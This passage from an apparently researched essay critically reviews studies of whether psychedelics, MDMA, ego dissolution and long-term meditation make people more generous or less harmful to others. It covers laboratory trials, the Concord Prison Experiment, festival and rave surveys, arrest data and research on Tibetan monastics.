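Dolder and colleagues also tested sharing by asking participants to choose repeatedly how to divide money between themselves and another person. The researchers converted the choices into an angle, with larger angles meaning more generosity. The money was real, but only four randomly selected participants received what they had earned.

LSD increased the angle in the sample as a whole, but the effect was barely significant, with a test statistic of 4.31 against a threshold of about 4.10. Neither dose group showed a significant effect alone. The amount of LSD in people's blood was unrelated to how much they shared. The researchers did not relate sharing to ego dissolution.

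Pokorny and colleagues gave 24 people hypothetical moral dilemmas, which typically ask whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. Psilocybin did not change their answers. The researchers concluded that the drug enhances empathy but not "moral behavior". This goes too far, because the participants only said what should happen in imaginary cases, and someone can become much kinder without changing those answers.

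In *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game*, Gabay, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018) studied how people respond to unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject very low offers, giving up money to punish the proposer. Some researchers consider this altruistic because it enforces a norm of fairness, while others see it as revenge.

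Nineteen men who had taken psychedelics before played the game once without any drug and once about an hour after an injection of 2 mg of psilocybin, when most of the effects had worn off. They responded to offers from a £20 stake. After psilocybin, the odds that they would reject an offer of 10% or 20% fell by about half. (The paper gives the odds ratio as 0.48 in its results and 0.42 in its abstract.)

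The men's odds of rejecting low offers also fell by 70% when a computer had generated the offers at random. Rejecting those offers punished nobody, so although psilocybin could have made the men more forgiving, forgiveness can't explain this change. They may have become less bothered by unfairness, more interested in the money, or more inclined to say yes to anything.

Familiarity with the game could also explain the result, because the drug-free session always came first. In the ReSource project, people spent less on punishment when they repeated similar games, even without training. Gabay and colleagues point out that 15 other volunteers had given consistent answers when they repeated the game, which makes this explanation less likely. Still, there was no placebo, and everyone knew when they were taking psilocybin.

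Accepting a low offer is also weak evidence of kindness, because a player earns more by accepting it than by rejecting it. But the men expected to receive only 1% of their earnings, so rejecting £4 cost them 4p. Gabay and colleagues did not report whether the men with the most ego dissolution rejected the fewest offers.

### MDMA as a comparison

MDMA (ecstasy) works mainly by releasing serotonin. It makes people feel warm, trusting and sociable, with little distortion of perception or loss of self compared with classic psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin. If ego dissolution is what makes people generous, classic psychedelics should increase generosity more than MDMA does.

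The existing experiments suggest otherwise, though none compared the drugs directly. In their second experiment, Gabay and colleagues gave 20 men 100 mg of MDMA on one day and a placebo on another. MDMA reduced the odds of rejecting unfair offers by 43% but did not significantly affect responses to a computer's offers, so the men seemed to be reacting to the people they thought they were playing with. When they proposed a split themselves, they offered 56% of the money on MDMA and 48% on placebo (*d* = 0.82).

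A player who offers half may only be trying to avoid rejection, but a player doesn't need to offer more than half to do that. Offers above half are therefore better evidence of costly generosity than the LSD result, and the men who made them had taken a drug that causes little ego dissolution. However, the same men showed no significant change on a questionnaire about dividing resources.

Borissova, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *Acute effects of MDMA on trust, cooperative behaviour and empathy*, also gave 25 previous MDMA users both 100 mg of the drug and a placebo. Participants felt euphoric and closer to others on MDMA, but they did not give more in a dictator game with £5, contribute more to a common fund or make higher offers in an ultimatum game. The researchers' analysis favoured the conclusion that MDMA had no effect on cooperation over the possibility that the study had missed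 one.

Borissova and colleagues hoped to confirm an earlier finding that people who took their own MDMA at home gave more in both games, but the people in that earlier study knew what they had taken. The other player's behaviour may also matter. King's College London's *MDMA makes people cooperative but not gullible* describes a game in which MDMA increased cooperation only with partners who had proved trustworthy.

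Dolder and colleagues thought LSD resembled MDMA in its emotional effects, except that LSD turned people's attention inwards more than outwards. Ego dissolution therefore seems unnecessary for drug-induced warmth. It could still add something MDMA lacks, such as a lasting change in values.

### Three months after one dose

The London trial by Rucker and colleagues is the best test of whether such a change affects behaviour. They randomly assigned 89 healthy volunteers to 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or a placebo. Each volunteer had a therapist throughout the session. They took several empathy tests and the same kind of sharing test that Dolder had used, before the session and again 8 and 85 days after it. Rucker and colleagues found no difference between psilocybin and placebo on any test.

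*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) is a later analysis of the same trial. On a questionnaire, the volunteers rated how much their values had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). Those who had taken psilocybin reported a larger increase in concern for others.

The table shows how far each psilocybin group differed from the placebo group after 85 days, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

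| Measure | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Reported change in concern for others | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.64) | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.77) |
| Change in agreeableness (personality questionnaire) | −0.75 (−2.47 to 0.97) | −0.67 (−2.37 to 1.03) |
| Change in sharing, in degrees | 3.4 (−0.16 to 6.97) | 2.4 (−1.16 to 6.06) |

The sharing result does not rule out a modest benefit. Both estimates favour psilocybin, the intervals only just include zero, and the trial was too small to detect subtle effects. But much of the gap arose because the placebo group became 3.3 degrees less generous. People who had taken 10 mg shared about as much as they had earlier, and those who had taken 25 mg shared slightly less.

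The volunteers who took psilocybin said they cared more about other people, but neither their sharing nor their agreeableness scores clearly improved. This may be partly because the values questionnaire asks people how much they have changed since a memorable experience, which encourages them to look for changes and credit the drug. The agreeableness questionnaire asks people to describe themselves before and after taking the drug, without asking whether they have changed.

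Oceanic boundlessness, a blissful feeling of unity, statistically accounted for part of the overall change in values. Anxious ego dissolution did not, which suggests that blissful unity matters more than loss of self alone. But people who have intense, blissful trips also have the most reason to believe that the trips changed them. The overall change in values was also about as large after 10 mg as after 25 mg, although ego dissolution normally increases with dose.

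Other recent work has mostly added self-reports. In a placebo-controlled study of 12 people, *Ayahuasca enhances functional connectivity in the third visual pathway* (2026), participants reported better social relationships a week after taking ayahuasca. *Psychedelic Use and Intimacy* (2025) reviewed nine laboratory studies, all of which found positive results on outcomes such as connectedness, empathy and relationship satisfaction. Reports from the participants' partners would help show whether their behaviour had changed.

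### The Johns Hopkins trials

Roland Griffiths, a psychopharmacologist at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues did ask people who knew the participants. Their trial, published in 2006, had 36 volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic and regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities. They took a high dose of psilocybin in one session and methylphenidate, a stimulant sold as Ritalin, in another. Methylphenidate was a better comparison than an inert placebo because people could feel it working. The staff supervising the sessions misidentified the drug in about a quarter of them.

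The researchers classified 22 of the 36 volunteers as having had a complete mystical experience after psilocybin, compared with 4 after methylphenidate. Two months after psilocybin, the volunteers reported better moods, more positive attitudes and more altruism than they did after methylphenidate. The researchers also telephoned three friends, relatives or colleagues of each volunteer and asked them to rate the volunteer on qualities such as patience and caring. These ratings improved slightly after psilocybin.

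The acquaintances' ratings are valuable because they concern how the volunteers behaved in ordinary life. But the volunteers chose the raters, who may well have heard about the session. Hearing someone describe a profound experience may lead a rater to see that person more kindly for a while.

*Evaluating the Potential Use of Serotonergic Psychedelics in Autism Spectrum Disorder* notes that the volunteers still reported altruistic and other positive social effects after 14 months. By then all of them had taken psilocybin, so there was no longer a comparison group. The same review reports that the 18 people in Griffiths's 2011 trial, who took four different doses and a placebo, reported such effects at every dose. The lasting effects generally grew with the dose, and acquaintances' ratings were consistent with them. That pattern suggests the drug had an effect, but people can also feel how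 strong a dose is and may expect more from a stronger one.

Griffiths's 2018 trial combined psilocybin with meditation and other spiritual practices. It had three groups of 25 people:

- One group took a very low dose and received standard support for their practice.
- Another took high doses and received the same support.
- The third took high doses and received much more support.

After six months, both high-dose groups reported feeling closer to others than the low-dose group did. They also reported gains in gratitude, forgiveness and sense of purpose, and acquaintances rated them more favourably. Griffiths's team attributed these improvements to the intensity of the mystical experience and to how much people practised. *Psychedelic Therapy's Transdiagnostic Effects* also lists gratitude and forgiveness among the benefits.

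No group combined a low dose with extra support, so the trial cannot separate the support's own effect from what it added to psilocybin's. Participants also chose how much to meditate, and those who were already becoming more considerate may have practised more. Still, the result fits better with the Buddhist view that insight needs accompanying training than with the idea that a single loss of self is enough.

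None of this isolates ego dissolution, since a mystical-experience score also includes joy and insight. Vollenweider and Smallridge describe a study of experienced meditators in which feelings of unity and sacredness during a psilocybin session best predicted changes in self-acceptance and appreciation of life four months later. Those changes mainly benefit the person who took the drug. According to the 2025 brain-imaging review, ego dissolution itself has predicted better psychosocial functioning after four months, but psychosocial functioning is broader than kindness.

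*Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness* calls the evidence on psychedelics and moral or prosocial change strongly mixed. It notes that the evidence for lasting increases in altruism consists of self-reports from three small studies. The acquaintances' ratings strengthen that evidence a little, but neither they nor the self-reports show that anyone gave up money or time.

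### Psilocybin for clergy

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins and New York University published a study of psilocybin in just under 30 clergy who had never taken a psychedelic. They randomly assigned the clergy to receive two doses about a month apart or to wait at least six months for the drug. Those who had taken psilocybin reported more improvement in their religious practice, their attitudes and their effectiveness as religious leaders than those still waiting.

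Clergy are interesting to study because they care for people as part of their work, and a congregation could say whether a minister had become more patient. But the main results were the clergy's own opinions. Everyone knew who had taken psilocybin, and the comparison group was on a waiting list, with little reason to report a transformation. Most participants were white Christians, and clergy who volunteer to take an illegal drug for its spiritual effects may differ considerably from those who would refuse.

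After Matthew Johnson, one of the study's researchers, complained to the university, an internal review found serious breaches of its research rules. People had worked on the study without the ethics board's approval, and the team had not properly disclosed or managed a funder's direct involvement. The published article acknowledges these failings. A funder who hopes that psychedelics will renew religion could influence what participants expect and how they describe their experiences, though the failings do not prove that the results are wrong.

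### The Concord Prison Experiment

The best-known attempt to change harmful behaviour with a psychedelic took place in a prison in Concord, Massachusetts, between 1961 and 1963. The Harvard psychologist Timothy Leary and his colleagues gave psilocybin to 32 prisoners as part of group therapy, sometimes taking it with them. They hoped the experience would help the men see their lives differently and stay out of prison after release. Return to prison is a much more objective measure than a man's opinion of his own kindness.

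Leary reported that about 32% of the men had returned to prison, compared with the 56% he would have expected from the prison's records. The experiment became famous as evidence that psychedelics could reform criminals.

In 1998 Rick Doblin, the founder of an organisation that campaigns for psychedelic therapy, published a follow-up that contradicted this claim. Leary had compared the share of his participants who returned to prison within about 10 months of release, on average, with the 56% of other prisoners who returned within 30 months. The rate for other prisoners after 10 months was about 34%, almost the same as in Leary's group. Doblin also traced the criminal records of 21 of the 32 men and found no sign that the treatment had reduced reoffending.

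Doblin's conclusion is more credible because he had good reason to hope for the opposite result. But it doesn't prove that psilocybin cannot reduce crime, since the group was small, Leary had no randomly chosen control group, and nobody measured how much ego dissolution the men experienced. Whether a man returns to prison also depends on how closely parole officers watch him, not only on what he does. Doblin thought a new trial might succeed if participants had proper support after release, which Leary's team had planned but largely failed to provide.

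## Surveys of psychedelic users and their values

Most laboratory studies of psychedelics and kindness have had fewer than 100 participants, too few to detect changes in rare behaviour such as violent crime. They also show little about people who take the drugs at a festival or with friends. Surveys can cover both, and the largest have included hundreds of thousands of people.

The main weakness of these surveys is self-selection. Respondents chose to take psychedelics, so they may have differed from other people beforehand. Many surveys also recruit through online psychedelic forums, where people who had good trips probably spend more time than people who had bad ones. Expectations may affect how respondents remember a trip from years ago and how they describe themselves now.

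A prospective survey, which questions the same people before and after they take a drug, avoids some of these problems. *From Egoism to Ecoism* used this method to study nature relatedness, a sense of connection with the natural world. Nature relatedness rose after a psychedelic experience, and ego dissolution statistically accounted for part of the rise. But the respondents had already scored 13–20% higher than similar populations before that experience. Earlier trips may have raised their scores, or nature lovers may be more likely to take psychedelics. Expectations could also explain some of the later rise. Also, people who feel close to nature do not necessarily treat other people well.

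### Festival-goers and moral concern

Forstmann, Yudkin and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 1,200 people at six multi-day gatherings in the United States and Britain for *Transformative experience and social connectedness mediate the mood-enhancing effects of psychedelic use*. Those who had recently taken psychedelics were in a better mood. Feeling transformed and more connected to others statistically accounted for part of this difference. The difference was larger among people who had taken the drug in the past 24 hours than among those who had taken it in the past week, but some people in the 24-hour group may still have been feeling its effects.

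The same team studied moral concern at these events in *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings* (Yudkin, Prosser and colleagues, 2022). They set up a booth with a sign reading "Play Games for Science" at festivals such as Burning Man in Nevada and Latitude in England. About 63% of participants said the event had transformed them at least somewhat. When asked what the experience was like, they gave the highest average rating to feeling socially connected to something larger than themselves (4.92) and the lowest to feeling that their self had dissolved (2.81).

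The researchers measured moral concern by asking how much free time participants would spend doing a favour for people at different social distances. Participants who had been at the event for longer offered more time to distant people. Yudkin and colleagues called this moral expansion and suggested that it arose partly because people felt transformed and connected to all humanity. But in their model, this route accounted for only about 3% of the association between days at the event and moral expansion (0.002 of about 0.073). The rest must come from something else about spending days at a festival, or about the people who stay longest.

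The analysis also adjusted for drug use, so the result is about festivals and provides little evidence about psychedelics. People who had taken psychedelics reported more transformation, but the researchers did not present moral expansion as an effect of the drugs.

Participants gave up nothing by offering imaginary favours, so the researchers also gave each of them ten tickets to exchange for prizes from a "mystery box" or give to an anonymous stranger. Participants gave away 62% of their tickets on average, compared with about 28% of the money in typical dictator games. Festival-goers may be generous, or people may part with tickets for unknown prizes more easily than with cash. Generosity did not increase with time at the event.

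In online surveys up to four weeks after the festivals and again after six months, people who felt more transformed gave away more tickets for a $50 gift-card draw. This link had not been statistically significant at the festivals, so Yudkin and colleagues suggested that generosity might develop later, as people reflect on their experience. There is little sign of such a delay, because the estimated link was nearly the same size at the festivals (0.11, with a standard error of 0.06) as in the first follow-up (0.14, with a standard error of 0.04). The follow-up sample was more than twice as large, which is enough to explain why only the later result was significant. There may be a weak link between feeling transformed and being generous, but it may arise because generous people are more inclined to describe an event as transformative.

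### Ravers and their own group

Someone who becomes more generous after an intense shared experience may be generous only to the people who shared it. Newson, Khurana and colleagues (2021), in *‘I Get High With a Little Help From My Friends’*, tested this with 481 people who had been to a rave in the past five years. They recruited most of them through a website that pays people to take part in research, and some through Reddit, Facebook and DJs on Instagram.

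Participants described their most awe-inspiring rave and rated how much it had changed them. They chose one of five pictures to show how close they felt to other ravers, and did the same for humanity. The closest option represented identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group. Finally, they divided an imaginary £10 between themselves, a charity that supports people at raves and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The researchers promised a real £100 to whichever charity received more, unless most people kept the money.

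On average, participants gave £4.49 to Médecins Sans Frontières, kept £3.14 and gave £2.37 to the rave charity. Those who said the rave had changed them more also gave more to the rave charity (standardised association 0.31), but no more to Médecins Sans Frontières (−0.06, not significant). Closeness to other ravers accounted for about a sixth of the association with giving to the rave charity.

People's feelings followed the same pattern. Those who had experienced more awe felt closer to other ravers (0.37) and slightly less close to humanity (−0.13). Newson and colleagues say in their abstract that bonding with humanity was unrelated to these events, but this small negative association was statistically significant.

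The extra money for the rave charity seems to have come mainly from what participants would otherwise have kept. By these figures, a participant whose rave had changed them one standard deviation more than average gave the rave charity about 90p more and Médecins Sans Frontières about 20p less, so they must have kept about 70p less for themselves. They were less selfish with the imaginary money, but the main beneficiaries were people like them. People who are generous to their own group may still be hostile to rival groups. Newson and colleagues cite research on British football fans in which those who were highly fused with their club and took more cocaine reported the most aggression towards rivals.

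Only 14% of the participants had taken a psychedelic at the rave they described, and many had taken alcohol or MDMA. People who had taken only psychedelics reported the most awe, but they had chosen both the drug and the party. The study therefore shows more about intense group events than about psychedelics. It also conflicts with Yudkin's festival study, in which feeling connected to all humanity predicted moral expansion better than feeling fused with the other festival-goers did. The festival study measured hypothetical favours and the rave study hypothetical donations, so neither shows how much people would give up for strangers.

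### Feeling connected and feeling small

Awe is a response to something vast, such as a mountain range, that people struggle to fit into their understanding of the world. Psychologists have often suggested that awe makes people kinder by making them feel small. Newson and colleagues could test this because their awe questionnaire had separate scores for self-diminishment and connectedness.

Feeling connected during the rave predicted both being changed by it (0.21) and feeling close to other ravers (0.31). The association between feeling small and being changed was almost exactly zero (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.10). Newson and colleagues suggest that ego dissolution may include both a shrinking self and an expanding one, in which people feel part of something larger. This distinction resembles the one between the Ego-Loss and Unity scores in Lynn's questionnaire. The results favour the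 explanation based on a larger self, though that self may include only the other people at the rave.

van Mulukom, Patterson and van Elk (2020), in *Broadening Your Mind to Include Others*, compared awe with ego dissolution more directly. They asked 414 psychedelic users, recruited largely from forums such as The Shroomery, to recall their most awe-inspiring trip of the past five years. Participants completed the Ego-Dissolution Inventory and an awe scale for that trip. They then answered questions about their present empathy, their sense of connectedness and their narcissism, especially the tendency to feel entitled and exploit others.

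People who remembered more awe now felt more connected and more motivated to empathise, and people with those qualities were less entitled and exploitative. Awe's associations with narcissism through connectedness and motivation to empathise were tiny (−0.03 and −0.04). Together, they imply that someone with one standard deviation more awe would score about 0.05 points lower on a four-point narcissism scale. Ego dissolution had no significant association with narcissism through either route.

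The narcissism scale was also unreliable, meaning that people answered related questions inconsistently. Its reliability was 0.35, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The average score was 0.49 out of 4, so most people had little room to score lower. On the full narcissism questionnaire, the psychedelic users scored slightly higher than the 104 non-users in the survey (2.78 compared with 2.44), mainly because they scored higher on grandiosity.

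Awe and ego dissolution are hard to compare in this survey because the measures overlap. After collecting the data, van Mulukom and colleagues left self-diminishment out of the awe score because it was too similar to ego dissolution. The remaining score measured vastness and connectedness, and only the connectedness part predicted current empathy and connectedness. The Ego-Dissolution Inventory also measures feelings of unity, so once the analysis controlled for connectedness, the inventory could mainly add information about loss of self, which did not predict any further reduction in narcissism. The survey therefore suggests that feeling connected matters more than losing the self, but it cannot show that either made anyone less narcissistic.

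Some people may even become more narcissistic after using psychedelics. *A Spectrum of Selves Reinforced in Multilevel Coherence* mentions many anecdotal reports of this, and notes that people can interpret an intense experience as a sign that they are special or chosen. A survey that reports averages could miss such cases.

### Arrests and violence

People's opinions of themselves affect their arrest records less than their answers to questions about their values. *The relationships of classic psychedelic use with criminal behavior* (2018) analysed 13 years of data from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, an annual American survey, covering more than 480,000 adults. People who had ever taken a classic psychedelic had 27% lower odds of having committed theft in the past year, 12% lower odds of assault and 18% lower odds of arrest for a violent crime. Their odds of having sold drugs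 were higher, as were those of users of almost every other illegal drug.

*Race and ethnicity moderate the associations between lifetime psilocybin use and crime* (Jones, Al-Suwaidi and colleagues, 2023) used 734,061 responses to the same survey from 2002 to 2020. The two samples overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. The table shows odds ratios for arrest in the past year, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio below 1 means people who had ever taken psilocybin had lower odds of arrest.

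| Arrest for | All adults | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 0.77 (0.63–0.93) | 0.78 (0.64–0.96) | 0.53 (0.27–1.04) | 1.02 (0.65–1.62) |
| Simple assault | 0.80 (0.67–0.97) | 0.81 (0.64–1.02) | 0.80 (0.45–1.43) | 0.89 (0.50–1.59) |
| Serious violence | 0.57 (0.41–0.79) | 0.58 (0.38–0.88) | 0.45 (0.16–1.26) | 0.67 (0.32–1.41) |
| Other crimes, including driving under the influence | 0.90 (0.83–0.97) | 0.91 (0.83–1.01) | 0.78 (0.54–1.14) | 0.97 (0.78–1.22) |

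Jones and colleagues concluded that psilocybin was not linked to fewer arrests among Black and Hispanic people, and suggested that racism might explain this. The data do not support that conclusion for Black respondents, whose odds ratios were lower than those of White respondents in every comparison. The results for Black respondents were not significant because only 1.7% of them had taken psilocybin, which made the estimates very uncertain. The estimates for Hispanic respondents were closer to 1, but also uncertain.

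The overall association is harder to dismiss as chance, but it may not be an effect of the drug. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, income, marital status, risk-taking and use of other drugs, so they were comparing psilocybin users with non-users who were similar in these respects, including whether they had tried cocaine or heroin. But the survey did not measure personality or reasons for taking drugs. A student who tries several drugs out of curiosity may differ greatly from a man who takes several to get through the day, and the student is probably more likely to try mushrooms.

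The association is also small in absolute terms. If 20 in 10,000 non-users were arrested for serious violence in a year, an odds ratio of 0.57 would mean about 11 in 10,000 users were. Nearly everyone in both groups avoids arrest, including many unkind people, and arrests also depend on whom the police watch. The survey recorded only whether people had ever taken psilocybin, so it cannot show whether those who had experienced ego dissolution committed fewer crimes.

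Smaller studies of violence between partners have conflicting results. *Aggressive behaviours associated with MDMA and psychedelics* describes a study of 302 prison inmates in which those with a history of hallucinogen use disorder were less than half as likely to be arrested for attacking a partner. Only 22 inmates had this history. In another study, of 150 men at high risk, hallucinogen use was linked to more partner violence, and the link was stronger than for other hard drugs. Both studies grouped classic psychedelics with other hallucinogens. *Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness* points out, about similar research on offenders, that people inclined to take psychedelics may already have differed in ways that affect crime.

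### Personality

If psychedelics made people kinder in general, they should raise agreeableness, the personality trait that covers empathy, cooperation and concern for others. Dolan (2026), in *Classic psychedelics linked to lasting increases in openness and drops in neuroticism*, reports on a *Journal of Psychopharmacology* review of 48 studies from 2016 to early 2025, of which 14 were experiments and 34 were observational.

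The most consistent changes were higher openness (curiosity and imagination) and lower neuroticism (the tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Changes in agreeableness varied between studies. Members of some religious groups that use ayahuasca were more agreeable than other people, but they also belong to a community with its own moral teaching. Rafael dos Santos, one of the reviewers, told Dolan that people who were already unusually open or neurotic might be more inclined to take psychedelics.

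The London psilocybin trial by Rucker and colleagues also found no clear change in agreeableness. Becoming more curious and less anxious may benefit the person who takes the drug, but it doesn't necessarily make them less selfish.

### The dispute over politics

Some researchers have looked for moral change in people's political views, especially authoritarian attitudes, which include deference to authority and a wish to punish people who defy convention. In 2018 Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris reported that these attitudes weakened in patients with severe depression after they took psilocybin. The study had only seven patients, all of whom knew they were taking the drug, and they may have become less hostile because they were less depressed. According to *Moral Psychopharmacology Needs Moral Inquiry*, another study found that people who had had intense psychedelic experiences held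 more liberal views, but liberals may be more willing to take psychedelics.

In *Right-Wing Psychedelia*, Pace and Devenot (2021) argue that psychedelics do not push people in any particular political direction. They cite users who remained authoritarian after taking the drugs, or who became radicalised after taking them many times. They attribute dramatic conversions to the person's mindset and surroundings. *Henri Michaux's program for the psychedelic humanities* similarly argues that the assumption that psychedelics make people more open to other cultures comes from the drugs' connection with the left-wing counterculture of the 1960s.

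One version of this view is that psychedelics amplify the politics people already have, much as Poulin thinks mindfulness amplifies existing aims. Pace and Devenot also allow for change, because someone who takes LSD among new friends may adopt their opinions. Anthropological evidence shows how much the surroundings can vary. *Moral Psychopharmacology Needs Moral Inquiry* contrasts Americans in the 1960s, who said psychedelics gave them a sense of universal love, with Amazonian societies that used them in rituals to prepare for violent conflict with other groups.

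Case studies show that some psychedelic users hold authoritarian views, but they cannot show the average effect of psychedelics. *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, published in 2026, reports three exploratory studies with different designs and populations. None found a significant change in authoritarian attitudes after psychedelic use. These results weaken the claim that psychedelics reliably make people less authoritarian, though they don't rule out a small effect or opposite effects in different settings. Even a reliable change in political opinions would not show that users had become kinder to the people around them.

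Two violent groups are well-known counterexamples to the idea that psychedelics make people peaceful. Charles Manson and his followers in California often took LSD together, and in August 1969 some of them murdered seven people. The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo made its own LSD and gave it to members in initiation rituals. In 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

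Repeated psychedelic use does not always make people kind, as these cases show. The cases do not establish that LSD caused the killings, since both groups had domineering leaders who demanded obedience. They also cannot be used to estimate how often psychedelic users become violent, because they leave out the many groups that took the drugs and harmed nobody.

A defender of ego dissolution could reply that the killers never truly lost their sense of self, which may be true, since nobody measured it. But if the only evidence for this is that they killed people, the defender has made kindness part of the definition of ego dissolution, and no survey could then test whether ego dissolution leads to kindness.

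## Monastics, long-term meditators and people who report awakening

Contemplative traditions usually describe awakening as the result of years or decades of practice, so short meditation trials and drug studies do not fairly test their claim. To test it fairly, researchers have to study monks and nuns, people with thousands of hours of meditation, and people who say they have permanently lost the ordinary sense of self. Such studies address the claim more directly than the trials do, but they are much weaker evidence of cause and effect because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a lifetime of practice.

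### What Tibetan monastics believed about the self

In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) expected Tibetan monastics to fear death less than other people and to be more generous, as the arguments of Śāntideva and Parfit imply. They compared monastics from two Tibetan settlements in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and mostly Christian or non-religious Americans recruited online. They also asked 30 senior monastic scholars how a good Buddhist should answer some of the questions.

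The researchers measured belief in a continuing self by asking 520 people how similar their personality, values and goals would be in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a core self stays the same throughout life. The monastics denied a lasting self far more strongly than any other group. In a further survey, 95% of the monastics said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the prospect of death, compared with 45% of lay Tibetans and none of the American Christians.

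All 60 monastics rated their similarity to themselves in five years as 0. This unanimity suggests that they were stating a doctrine, since a shy monk will probably still be shy in five years. However, in an earlier report on the same research, Garfield and colleagues found signs that the monastics' training had also changed how they thought about other things. Participants read about scientists who gave a horse all the typical features of a deer, or turned a tie into shoelaces. Hindus, Americans and lay Tibetans were much more likely to say that the horse was still a horse than that the tie was still a tie, as if animals had a hidden essence. This difference was much smaller among the monastics.

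### Fear of death and one dose of medicine

The fear questionnaire had 31 statements about what people might find frightening about dying in a year's time. Four were about self-annihilation, for example "the loss and destruction of the self". The monastics' overall fear of death was similar to that of most other groups, but they feared annihilation much more than any other group did.

Participants then imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine and live six months longer, or give it to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, and the time the stranger would gain rose from a month or less to more than five years.

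| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
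| Non-religious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

Nearly three-quarters of the monastics therefore preferred six more months of life for themselves to more than five years for somebody else. Age differences did not explain the results, and the monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did. Garfield and colleagues concluded that "a little Buddhism may be worse than none at all" for people who want to become less egoistic.

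They also saw some support for Śāntideva's view that fear of annihilation makes people selfish, because the monastics scored highest on both. But this compares groups, and neither article reports whether the monastics who were most afraid were also the least willing to give up the medicine.

### Objections to the monastic results

The choice was hypothetical, so the monastics may just have been more honest than the other groups about what they would do. Nichols and colleagues reply that all three comparison groups would then have to be less honest, which they see no reason to believe. Monastics whose religion prizes compassion also have a motive to look generous, so if anything they might have overstated their generosity.

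A monk might also think that his life does more good than a stranger's, though the instructions make this less plausible because they described the stranger as "very much like you". A more serious problem is that the researchers did not ask lay Tibetans or Bhutanese the medicine question, so the monastics' answers could reflect something about Tibetan culture or life in exile rather than monastic training. This objection applies less to the fear results, because lay Tibetans had the lowest average fear of annihilation of all the groups surveyed.

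The fear results may have a different flaw. On the fear questionnaire, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect", whereas on the core-self questions 7 meant strong agreement. The researchers later reversed the fear scores, so a monk who overlooked the change in scale and chose low numbers to deny being afraid would have counted as very afraid. If all the monastics had done this, their true average would be 2.26, close to the 2.23 that the scholars gave for a good Buddhist. The match may be a coincidence, since the lay Tibetans seem to have used the same scale correctly, and a misread scale could not explain the answers about medicine.

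Buddhists would probably object that believing in no-self is different from realising it. The Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa distinguished two kinds of attachment to the self. One comes from bad philosophy, and good arguments can remove it. The other is innate, and only prolonged meditation can remove it. None of the participants were long-term meditators. Jarrett (2018), in *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?*, describes the monastics as monks in training who meditated daily but had not practised for many years.

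Nichols and colleagues largely accept this objection. They suggest that remembering the past and imagining the future gives everyone a strong feeling of being the same person, whatever their philosophy. Even the celebrated Tibetan yogi Milarepa, in his life story, describes being overcome with grief on finding his mother's bones, with no hint that this happened to someone else. The monastics may therefore still have felt like lasting selves while believing that no self would survive death. That would make death more frightening for them than for Christians or Hindus, who expect their souls to continue. It does not explain why non-religious Americans, many of whom presumably expect nothing after death, were so much less afraid than the monastics.

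The distinction between belief and realisation is a good reason not to treat the study as a test of awakening. But anyone who relies on this distinction must accept that people can study no-self intensively, sincerely affirm it and still be no more generous, at least in their written answers. As with questionnaires on awakening, researchers would also need to identify realisation without counting generosity as part of it. Recognition by a tradition is not a reliable guide to conduct, since some recognised masters have abused their students.

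### Interviews with people who say the self has gone

In *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences*, Jeffery Martin (2020) describes interviews with 319 adults who reported persistent non-symbolic experience, his neutral term for states that others call enlightenment, non-duality or union with God. The experience had to have lasted at least a year, and participants had to belong to a community that gave their claim some validity. He found the first participants through books and public documents, then asked them to recommend others.

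Participants were 54 years old on average and had been in the state for about ten years. Almost four-fifths were men, and 72% lived in the United States. About 14% had never meditated. Around half had taken hallucinogens, though none said a drug had triggered the change. Most interviews lasted between 6 and 12 hours.

Martin sorted the accounts into a series of "locations", a word he chose because "stages" would imply that some were better than others. About 95% of participants belonged to the first four:

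- In Location 1, the self feels larger and less confined to the body. Thoughts about oneself become quieter, and bad moods pass quickly.
- In Location 2, people no longer feel that there is an observer at the centre of their experience. Some say there is seeing but nobody who sees.
- In Location 3, people feel united with God or with a consciousness that is everywhere. They describe one constant emotion that mixes compassion, joy and love.
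- In Location 4, people report no individual self, no thoughts about themselves, no power to make decisions and usually no emotions.

If these descriptions are accurate, compassion dominates people's emotional lives in Location 3 but disappears as a feeling in Location 4, where the loss of self is more complete, so it does not simply grow as the sense of self weakens. People who had moved to Location 4 nevertheless said they felt better than before. Some who went further said a kind of love returned, but often described it in terms most people would not recognise as love.

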